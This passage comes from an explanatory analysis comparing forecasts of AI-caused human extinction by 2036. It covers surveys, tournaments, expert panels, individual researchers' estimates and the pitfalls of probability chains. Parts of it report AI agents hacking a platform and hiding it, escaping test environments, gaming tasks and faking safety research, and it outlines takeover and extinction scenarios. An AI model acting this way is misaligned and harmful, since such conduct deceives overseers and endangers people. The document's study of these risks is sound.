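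The institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the existing trend would continue.

The AI results matter most for the superforecasters' extinction figure because that figure depended on slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked for the risk of extinction by 2100 if very powerful AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% without that assumption. (The 0.225% is lower than the earlier 0.38% because it comes from this later survey.) The two medians also suggest how sceptical the group was that such AI would arrive by 2070. One person who gave both figures could put the chance at no more than 22.5%, because a higher chance would raise the total risk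 above 0.225%. This limit needn't hold exactly for a group's medians.

Opinion has since moved a long way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work for no more than five times what they cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a 75% chance that it would exist by 2065, which together imply a 60% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80% for 2100. If they kept the 1% risk from 2022 and adopted the experts' dates, their total would be at least 0.6% instead of 0.225%. That 0.6% covers the rest of the century, while The Independent's 0.85% covers only ten years, so to reconcile the two, the superforecasters would have to expect faster progress and also think powerful AI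 more dangerous than they did in 2022.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The largest set of answers comes from the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023. Each person received one of three versions of the survey's question about extinction, chosen at random. The first version, which Kauk later put to language models, was about the chance that progress in AI would lead to extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The second added "within the next 100 years". The third named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

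| Version | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI cause, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Any AI cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Loss of control over AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the median answer to the third version should have been no higher than the median for the first. It was twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so the inconsistency appeared only across the group. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. An effect this large is a reason not to treat the difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys as meaningful.

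The means are about three times the medians in the first two rows because a few people gave very high answers. An invented group of ten researchers reproduces the pattern almost exactly. Suppose they answer

0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 75%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers sum to 143.6, so the mean is 14.4%, the same as in the real survey's second version. Four of the ten people answered at least 10%, compared with 41% in the real survey. The 75% answer makes up more than half of the sum, and without it the mean would be 7.6%. If the four lowest answers had all been zero, the mean would be less than half a percentage point lower and the median would be the same.

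"AI researchers put the risk at 5%" and "AI researchers put the risk at 14%" can describe the same survey answers. The 5% is the median, or the typical researcher's answer, while the 14% is the average over all researchers, including the minority who expect disaster. Researchers don't agree on either figure.

Only the 100-year version of the question can be converted to a ten-year figure. If the yearly risk is constant, a median of 5% over the century becomes 0.51% over ten years, and a mean of 14.4% becomes 1.5%. The Independent's 0.85% falls between them, but the figures are not directly comparable because the researchers' estimates include disempowerment as well as extinction. The conversion also assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the century, which few people believe.

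A common objection to the survey is that worried people were more likely to answer it. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. The survey's lead researcher replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started reached the end, so hardly anyone left when they saw the extinction questions. The most convincing reply is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have answered because of strong feelings about the subject.

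That defence shows that the 5% fairly represents the field's opinion, but not that the opinion is accurate. The same FAQ advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates. One reason is that the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for every *occupation* 69 years later, at 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

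Selection can greatly change a survey's results when nobody guards against it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a close variant of the undated question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The Harvard version was asked two years later, offered ranges to choose from, and added a condition that AI development continue unimpeded. But the main reason for the gap is probably that people who go to an event about AI and extinction are already worried.

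### Eight weeks of argument

The 2022 tournament ended with its two sides far apart, possibly because they had too little time to understand each other. The same institute tried again in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with eleven people who were seriously concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned participants. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

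The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's final figure was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

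The sceptics and the concerned group largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

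The project also looked for *cruxes*, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, and a no would reassure the concerned group. But the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about 95% of the disagreement in place.

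The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, which suggests that the dispute was largely about timing, the central question for a ten-year forecast. Some sceptics found even their own low figures alarming, and one wrote that they considered a 1% risk high.

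One reader objected to the definition, estimating that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to expect from AI, because machines could take over permanently without the economy collapsing or the population falling very low. But the narrower definition is better for a comparison with The Independent's question, because the event it describes is closer to extinction.

### The expert panel of 2026

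The tournament, the survey of researchers and the eight-week project all date from 2022 or 2023. The institute runs a standing panel to get newer estimates of the risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and government policy. The institute puts many of the same questions to superforecasters and the public.

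The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included a question about an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts answered twice, once assuming that AI progress is slow until 2030 and AI remains a capable assistant, and once assuming that progress is rapid and AI equals or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

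| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' overall figures, without either assumption, are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall figure would be a weighted average of the two rows. For 2050, a weight *w* on rapid progress has to satisfy

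1% + *w* × (5% − 1%) = 2%

which gives *w* = 25%. The 2030 column gives 24%. The match is surprisingly good for medians of answers from different people, and suggests that the experts' estimates hang together. The same weight would imply about 4% by 2100.

Whether 0.85% is consistent with the experts' forecasts also depends on how fast AI progresses. Linear interpolation between their 2030 and 2050 figures gives a chance of catastrophe by September 2036 of about 0.34% if progress is slow and 2.1% if it is rapid. Extinction is only one kind of catastrophe, so 0.85% is too high under the slow-progress forecast. It is consistent with the rapid-progress forecast if about 40% of AI-caused catastrophes would kill everyone.

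In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about the effect of smaller disasters. Some expected an early accident to frighten governments into imposing protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster estimated 70%, and the public 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that if such an event happened at all, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035.

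Thresholds like these explain some of the frightening headlines about expert opinion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 participants estimated at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable intangible harm, a much lower threshold than the panel's.

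### People who work on AI safety

The highest figures come from people who work on the danger professionally. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean 34% and the range 5% to 95%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

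The question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered disease would also count. At least one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war. Disempowerment also accounts for an unknown share of the estimates. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on events after today's humans were gone.

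The median respondent thought there was an even chance that, by 2033, AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Spreading 25% evenly over the rest of the century gives about 3.8% for a decade, but given that timeline, many respondents presumably expected much of the danger before 2036.

Selection is a bigger problem here than in the survey of researchers, because people who think AI is harmless rarely become leaders in AI safety. One critic of the survey added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had circulated essays promoting some of those ideas. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading any of the essays. The figure is useful for learning what this community believes, but it isn't evidence that studying the problem makes people worried, since worry is a large part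 of why they study it.

### Which figures belong beside 0.85%

| Group and year | Event | Horizon | Median | Use beside 0.85% in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2050; 2100 | 0.03%; 0.38% | Fair, after adjusting the date |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2050; 2100 | 1.1%; 3% | Fair, after adjusting the date |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | 5% | Poor: broader event, long horizon |
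| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% | Fair, as an upper limit |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 20% | Poor: long horizon, risk probably uneven |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030; 2050 | 0.3%; 2% | Fair, as an upper limit |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | Not comparable |

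Only the 2022 tournament included a question about extinction alone. Linear interpolation between its 2030 and 2050 forecasts gives a probability by September 2036 of about 0.009% for the superforecasters and about 0.33% for the AI experts. The Independent's 0.85% is roughly a hundred times the superforecasters' figure and two and a half times the experts'.

The panel's figures are much newer, but they are for catastrophe rather than extinction, which must be less likely. The panel's straight-line figure for September 2036 is again about 0.8%. The superforecasters' 2022 answers implied that about 18% of AI-caused catastrophes would end in extinction. Applying that share gives rough extinction estimates of 0.14% from the panel's 0.8% and 0.38% from the 2.1% that AIRO's forecasts imply. The share is uncertain because the superforecasters doubted that powerful AI would arrive soon, and a more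 capable system would presumably be better at finding survivors.

The Independent's estimate is higher than all of these, usually by a factor of two to six. The people who gave the lower figures have underestimated AI before, so the higher one may well be an improvement. The typical superforecaster or panel expert seems to believe the risk is below 0.85%, so 0.85% is not a low estimate by their standards.

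### Why a market can't supply a better number

Betting markets often do well on elections and interest rates because traders lose money when they are wrong. That incentive doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet. A contract that pays $1 in September 2036 only if AI has killed everyone is worthless to the buyer whether the true chance is 0.85%, 10% or 50%, so even somebody certain of doom has no financial reason to pay anything for it.

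The price could also stay too high, because traders may earn more from a savings account than from correcting it. A trader who sells the contract at 5 cents has to set aside 95 cents to cover the possible payout. Ten years later they collect $1, a return of about 0.5% a year. If a savings account pays 4% and the market pays no interest on deposits, selling is more profitable than saving only when the price is above 32 cents. Any price below that could persist even if it is too high.

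Extinction risk can distort prices on other questions as well. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* sets out a toy model. Half of the time a contract pays $1, a third of the time it pays nothing, and in the remaining sixth the trader breaks even, which can stand for the cases in which everyone is dead and money no longer matters. The fair price *p* is then

*p* = 0.5 + *p*/6

or 60 cents, although the event has only a 50% chance of happening. In effect, traders bet on what will happen if they survive. In principle someone could work backwards from such prices to the risk of extinction. But a risk of 0.85% would move a 50-cent contract by less than half a cent, far too little to detect.

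The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets to refuges where people could survive a disaster. Ticket prices should rise with the danger, because a ticket is worth more to buyers who expect to need it. *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, an essay on using betting markets to guide government, accepts that many disasters would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone. Its main objection is that people are irrational about such risks and a market can do little to correct them. Refuges would also be no use against an AI system determined to find the people inside. Ticket prices would therefore measure the risk of catastrophes that people expect to survive, but not of the kind in The Independent's question.

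Loans avoid the problem of collecting a bet after extinction, because the person who expects extinction gets the money first. Suppose a lender provides $100 now, both sides could otherwise earn 4% a year, and the borrower repays in 2036 if humanity survives. A borrower who puts the risk at 0.85% breaks even by repaying $149.29, which is 4.1% annual interest. One who puts it at 10% breaks even by repaying $164.47, or 5.1%. The Independent's estimate and a 10% risk therefore differ by about one percentage point of interest, and a lender might easily charge more than that for the ordinary risk that the borrower won't pay.

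## Individual researchers' estimates and the reasoning behind them

Someone who expects AI to kill everybody soon can act on that belief without a lender or a betting market by no longer saving for old age, as Nate Soares did about ten years ago. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that when a podcast host asked him whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point".

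That is at least 59 times The Independent's 0.85%, for the same event over almost the same ten years. Most other well-known figures are harder to compare with it, because they are for different events or periods.

### What each person meant

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. He thinks human actions over a period of two to ten years will decide the outcome, but the deaths could come later, so his 50% isn't a ten-year forecast. He says he isn't claiming precision and that the figure reflects several basic, unresolved disagreements.

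Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the highest figure. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) reports that he put the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9%. If the risk is the same every year, that comes to 50% over ten years, about where Soares starts. Axios quotes Yampolskiy at 99.99%, which would mean 60% over ten years if it also covers a century. He argues that no AI system deployed so far has been completely reliable. His near-certainty of extinction also depends on the assumption that a single failure of a future system could kill everyone, which his critics reject.

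Dario Amodei's 25% estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which includes many outcomes besides extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, gives 10% to 20%, and Axios gives no time frame for his estimate. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a reply to forecasts of doom, writes that Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI extinguishing humanity between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. Alexander's own post, *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, is more specific. He defines a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a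 30% chance that something else permanently ruins its prospects, such as a dictatorship, a nuclear war or an engineered disease. Together these make 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), so a journalist could fairly quote him at 20% or 44%, depending on the event.

On the low side, Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Turning that into a number would require an estimate for nuclear war. In July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that he was at "maybe 3%", up from "vanishingly unlikely" two months earlier. He was alarmed less by the thought of malicious machines than by Elon Musk, whom he described as a powerful and reckless man with poorly controlled AI and plans for billions of robots. The essay starts with literal extinction but ends with "significant harm to the world", so it is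 unclear which of the two the 3% refers to.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | Extinction caused by AI | 100 years |
| Nate Soares | Above 50% | No humans left | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Scott Alexander | 20% | The first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity | None |
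| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | "Doom" | None |
| Gary Marcus | "Maybe 3%" | Between extinction and serious harm | None |
| Yann LeCun | Below the chance of nuclear holocaust | "Doom" | None |

Averaging this column would be a mistake. But these people have also explained how they think the disaster would or wouldn't happen, and their reasons are easier to compare than their numbers.

For AI to kill everyone by September 2036, three things have to happen before then. A system powerful enough to overcome humanity has to exist, people have to lose control of it, and every person has to die.

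### Whether AI becomes powerful enough in time

The best measurements here come from METR, whose tests the sceptics and the concerned group picked as a crux in 2023. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

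Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 more doublings. At the current pace, that would happen by autumn 2028. If doublings took twice as long from now on, it would happen by summer 2030. Even with that slowdown, very capable systems could arrive six years before the end of The Independent's forecast period.

METR's tasks are mostly software, though, and nobody is trying to stop the AI from finishing them. A system that can do a year's programming unaided might not be able to defeat governments that had noticed it. It might also complete the programming only half the time, and an AI plotting against humanity would presumably not act without a better chance of success.

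The usual argument against fast progress is that growth has to stop somewhere. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued that training ever larger models had hit a wall in 2024, and that later gains were smaller and confined to fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The first claim has not held up as a prediction. The second has held up better, since METR's clearest results are also on tasks with checkable answers, but METR reports improvement on hard-to-score tasks as well.

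Alexander's better reasons for expecting delay are that the world may run short of computing power around 2028 and that models have less text to learn from once they pass the level of the cleverest people. But he points out that in chess and Go, AI took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

The main uncertainty is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Alexander calls it one of the largest blank spots in his view of the future. It could speed up AI progress enormously, or it could stall because millions of artificial researchers have to share too few computers. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, objects that there is no evidence today for the runaway version. That's fair, but METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and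 optimisation, which are a good part of AI researchers' work.

Powerful AI may also exist for years before it becomes impossible to stop. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs exists by 2034, and an even chance that the point of no return follows within ten years. In his most likely scenario, such AI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s, when the ten years covered by The Independent's forecast will probably be over. Someone can therefore be seriously worried about AI and still think those ten years are fairly safe.

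### Whether people lose control of it

Soares thinks that AI companies can't choose what their systems end up wanting. Training rewards behaviour, but the drives that produce it may not be the ones the companies intended. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, he compared this to human evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but still produced humans who invented contraception. An AI that learned to be helpful in training might likewise want something only loosely connected with helping people, and the difference might not show until it was powerful enough to act freely.

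Current systems already give some support to this. Alexander notes that many of them cheat, or find ways to score well on a task without doing it. Irving worries that losing control wouldn't require exotic abilities. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the abilities he lists as hacking, persuasion, hiding one's thoughts from humans, and planning and coordination between agents. He thinks these are very close to what companies train for on purpose. For example, a company that sells software agents wants them to plan, work in teams, and find security holes before criminals do.

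None of this gives machines a motive to take over the world, and Marcus (2026) objects on this point in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will try any time soon, though he accepts that superintelligence will presumably come eventually.

Alexander gives the fullest case for optimism. Language models have turned out surprisingly friendly, and they seem to understand human values in detail, which people once thought might be impossible to teach. Companies can use this understanding in training by having one model judge another's answers. He also takes comfort from *emergent misalignment*, the finding that a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way often starts misbehaving in others. This suggests that models treat "good by human standards" as one broad quality, so training them to be good in some respects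 may make them good in others.

Alexander's other reason for hope is that AI could do the safety research itself. If AI systems roughly match the best human researchers before any can overpower humanity, companies could run millions of them on the problem. An untrustworthy AI might only pretend to work on it, but Alexander replies that such an AI would need the research too, since it will want its successor to share its own strange goals. It would have to do good research in secret while giving people convincing fakes, and researchers with good lie detectors might catch it.

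Alexander puts the overall chance that the first unstoppable AIs want humanity gone at 20%, but says it would be 50% if companies did only as much about safety as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. The probability of this second step therefore depends partly on how much companies choose to do. The size of that effect is a guess, and Alexander admits that most researchers who know the technical details are more pessimistic than he is.

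According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report said that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This is good evidence that the danger has not arrived, but for a forecast that runs to 2036, it serves more as a list of abilities to watch. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete is already growing quickly.

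Gioino reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. Soares found the July attack hopeful because it publicly demonstrated parts of his argument and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed by Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, still thinks the pessimists are mistaken.

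How much such incidents should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how much more likely they are in a future where people lose control of very powerful AI than in one where people keep it. Suppose the forecaster started with a 10% chance of losing control. If the incidents were twice as likely in a future where that happens, the estimate should rise to 18%. For the estimate to reach 35%, they would have to be almost five times as likely.

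Five seems too high. Early failures are common with technologies that people later master, and people detected what these agents did, whereas a really dangerous system would wait. Alexander thinks there is a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the arrival of COVID did. The July attack evidently fell short of that. But clumsy, visible misbehaviour gives people a reason to act while they still can, so the attack can be evidence both that AI systems have bad aims and that somebody will do something about them.

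### Whether everyone dies, and by when

Soares told Clearer Thinking that if powerful AI systems don't care about humans at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *But why would the AI kill us?* adds a tactical reason: "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Survivors could also build a rival AI, which would be a more serious threat than the survivors themselves.

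A commenter on that essay accepts that a takeover could well kill billions but puts the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that he expects a takeover by misaligned AI to kill large fractions of humanity, but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the subject is very speculative.

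An AI could take over the world without killing everyone in it. It would have to defeat or deceive the governments, armies, AI companies and perhaps other AIs that could stop it, but it wouldn't have to act against people who couldn't, such as those in a fishing village in Greenland. Once it was in charge, leaving the remaining people alive would take only a tiny share of the resources it controlled, so they might survive if it had even a faint preference for keeping them.

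But even a tiny share of an enormous total can be a lot to give up. If sparing the Earth delayed an AI's expansion into space and made it lose one galaxy in a billion, it would be giving up a whole galaxy to satisfy a faint preference. The argument that it would spare the Earth works only if it values each additional galaxy less than the last or wants some variety, and nobody knows whether either would be true.

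Greenblatt thinks these disagreements shouldn't much affect what people do, because a takeover is a disaster worth preventing whether its chance of causing extinction is 10% or 90%. That seems right as advice, but the difference changes a forecast of extinction ninefold, and a takeover that left a million people alive would not count as extinction.

Sceptics also doubt that anything could kill everyone, even deliberately. Marcus points out that humans are genetically diverse, spread across the planet and resourceful. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Hamiel quotes their conclusion that they couldn't show that AI "could definitely create an extinction threat to humanity", but couldn't rule it out. He advises always asking people who predict extinction how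 it would happen.

Soares responds by comparing his confidence to playing chess against the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He would be sure of the result but less sure which piece would give checkmate. This is a good reply to the demand for details, since the plan to fear most from a cleverer opponent is one that humans can't think of in advance. It answers RAND less well, because Carlsen starts with as many pieces as his opponent and would lose to a decent club player if he had only a king and two pawns. How much an AI would control at the start is a large part of the dispute. The comparison also doesn't help estimate when AI might end humanity, since someone playing Carlsen may be certain of losing but have no idea whether the game will last 30 moves or 90.

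For a ten-year forecast, the date matters about as much as the outcome. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, ends quickly. As Pinker quotes it, an AI spends about three months building factories and solar panels around people, then releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, when it no longer needs anybody, and sends drones after the survivors. A real system would probably depend for some time on people to run power stations, dig mines and make computer chips, and if it killed them too early it would stop running. Soares says that the real question isn't how AI kills people but "how does it become self-sufficient?", as Esposito (2026) quotes him in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*.

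Extinction could therefore come long after people had lost control. An AI might take over in 2034, spend ten years replacing human workers with robots, and then let its industry make the planet uninhabitable. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), by a researcher who thinks extinction may be more likely than not, describes a second route called "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence little by little rather than in a sudden takeover. This could easily take decades. In both cases, most people would still be alive when the ten years covered by The Independent's forecast ended, although the outcome would already be settled.

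Observation helps less with this step than with the other two, because nobody has seen an AI system in control of a country, let alone how it treats the inhabitants.

### Two worked illustrations

The following numbers are invented. Nobody quoted here has endorsed them, and there is no evidence that The Independent's forecaster used anything similar. Each number is the probability of a step given that the steps to its left have happened.

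| Illustration | Powerful enough AI in time | People lose control of it | Everyone dies by September 2036 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50% | 10% | 17% | 0.85% |
| Higher | 80% | 35% | 40% | 11.2% |
| Higher divided by lower | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 13 |

The first row, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.17, gives The Independent's 0.85%. The second, 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.4, gives about 11%, which fits Hubinger's "more than 10%". A person could hold either set of estimates without sounding unreasonable, though the results differ by a factor of about 13.

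Loss of control contributes more to the gap than either of the other steps, though slightly less than the two combined. Starting from the lower row and changing only the chance that AI arrives in time, from 50% to 80%, raises the result from 0.85% to 1.4%. Changing only the last step raises it to 2%, and changing only the chance of losing control raises it to 3%. If real disagreements look like this, debating when powerful AI will arrive is the least useful way to settle them, although people spend a lot of time on it.

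But a low figure for extinction is a poor guide to how worried a forecaster is about AI. Someone could accept the higher row's first two figures, which together give a 28% chance that people lose control of a very powerful AI, and with it humanity's future, by 2036. If they then followed Greenblatt on the last step and put the chance of complete extinction before the deadline at 3%, they would get 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.03, or 0.84%, which is almost the same as the automated forecaster's answer.

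Alexander hasn't done a similar calculation himself, but his published answers provide the numbers for one. Interpolating linearly between his dates, and treating the wait for human-level AI and the subsequent wait for the point of no return as independent, gives about a 20% chance that the point of no return comes before September 2036. Multiplying by his 20% chance that the AIs which pass it want humanity gone gives about 4%. In those futures people would be doomed by 2036 but not necessarily dead. If about one in five of those futures reached extinction by the deadline, the chance would be close to 0.85%. Alexander's views are therefore compatible with The Independent's estimate, although Pinker presents him as a prophet of doom.

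### When multiplying misleads

Treating related steps as unrelated can make the combined probability far too low, as in the earlier three-step example, where accounting for the relationship raised it from 0.8% to 7.2%. The 4% calculated from Alexander's answers has the same weakness, because whatever makes human-level AI arrive early, such as recursive self-improvement, would probably also shorten the wait for the point of no return. If the earliest arrivals always came with the shortest waits, the chance of passing that point before September 2036 would be about 35% instead of 20%, and the 4% would become 7%.

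The three steps can share hidden causes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In a dangerous world, where progress is fast and AI is hard to control, the steps have chances of 90%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 22.5%. In a safe world each step has a chance of 10%, which gives 0.1%. The true risk is the average, 11.3%. A forecaster who averaged each step first would get 50%, 30% and 30%, which multiply to only 4.5%. That forecaster has overlooked that if powerful AI does arrive in time, the world is probably the dangerous one, where the other two steps are also more likely.

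The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio avoids this in his own formula for the risk of catastrophe:

*P*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − (1 − *P*<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>C</sub>)) × (1 − *P*<sub>D</sub>)

Condition A must hold, at least one of B and C must hold, and D must fail. Since nobody knows the four probabilities, he recommends calculating the whole product for many plausible sets of values, for example from a poll of experts, and then averaging the results. Requiring only one of B and C is also useful because it allows for more than one route. A simple three-step chain leaves out, for example, a person who deliberately uses an obedient AI to make a plague, which is closer to what Marcus fears.

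The steps can also be linked in the opposite direction, because the later powerful AI arrives, the less time remains for the other two steps. If it arrives in 2035, it still counts for the first step but leaves about a year for the others. A forecaster who estimates the last step as if AI will arrive next year will make the total too high.

Long chains of steps cause a separate problem. Suppose a story of extinction has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of happening once the previous ones have, so that the whole story has about a 60% chance. A cautious forecaster might think 95% sounds overconfident and write 85% for each step, which lowers the total to about 20%. The same caution lowers the total further with every added step, so a forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by describing it in enough detail.

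The same trick can also produce a high estimate. If survival requires ten safeguards to all hold, and each gets a cautious 85%, the chance of disaster comes out at 80%. Alexander prefers to think of many ways for things to go well, all of which a misaligned AI would have to get past. Soares describes a world where almost no safeguard that people now know how to build would hold. Much of the difference between their estimates comes from whether they think it is disaster or survival that requires many things to all happen.

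## What such a probability means, and whether decisions can rest on it

Forecasters who count the steps to disaster and those who count the steps to survival both end up with a percentage for an event that can happen only once. It isn't obvious what such a percentage means, because people use probabilities in two ways.

On the *frequency* reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens. An insurer who gives a driver a 3% chance of an accident this year means that about 3 in 100 similar drivers will have one. An estimate of 0.85% would then mean that AI destroys humanity in about one in 118 worlds like this one. We can observe only one such world, so nobody can count how often this happens.

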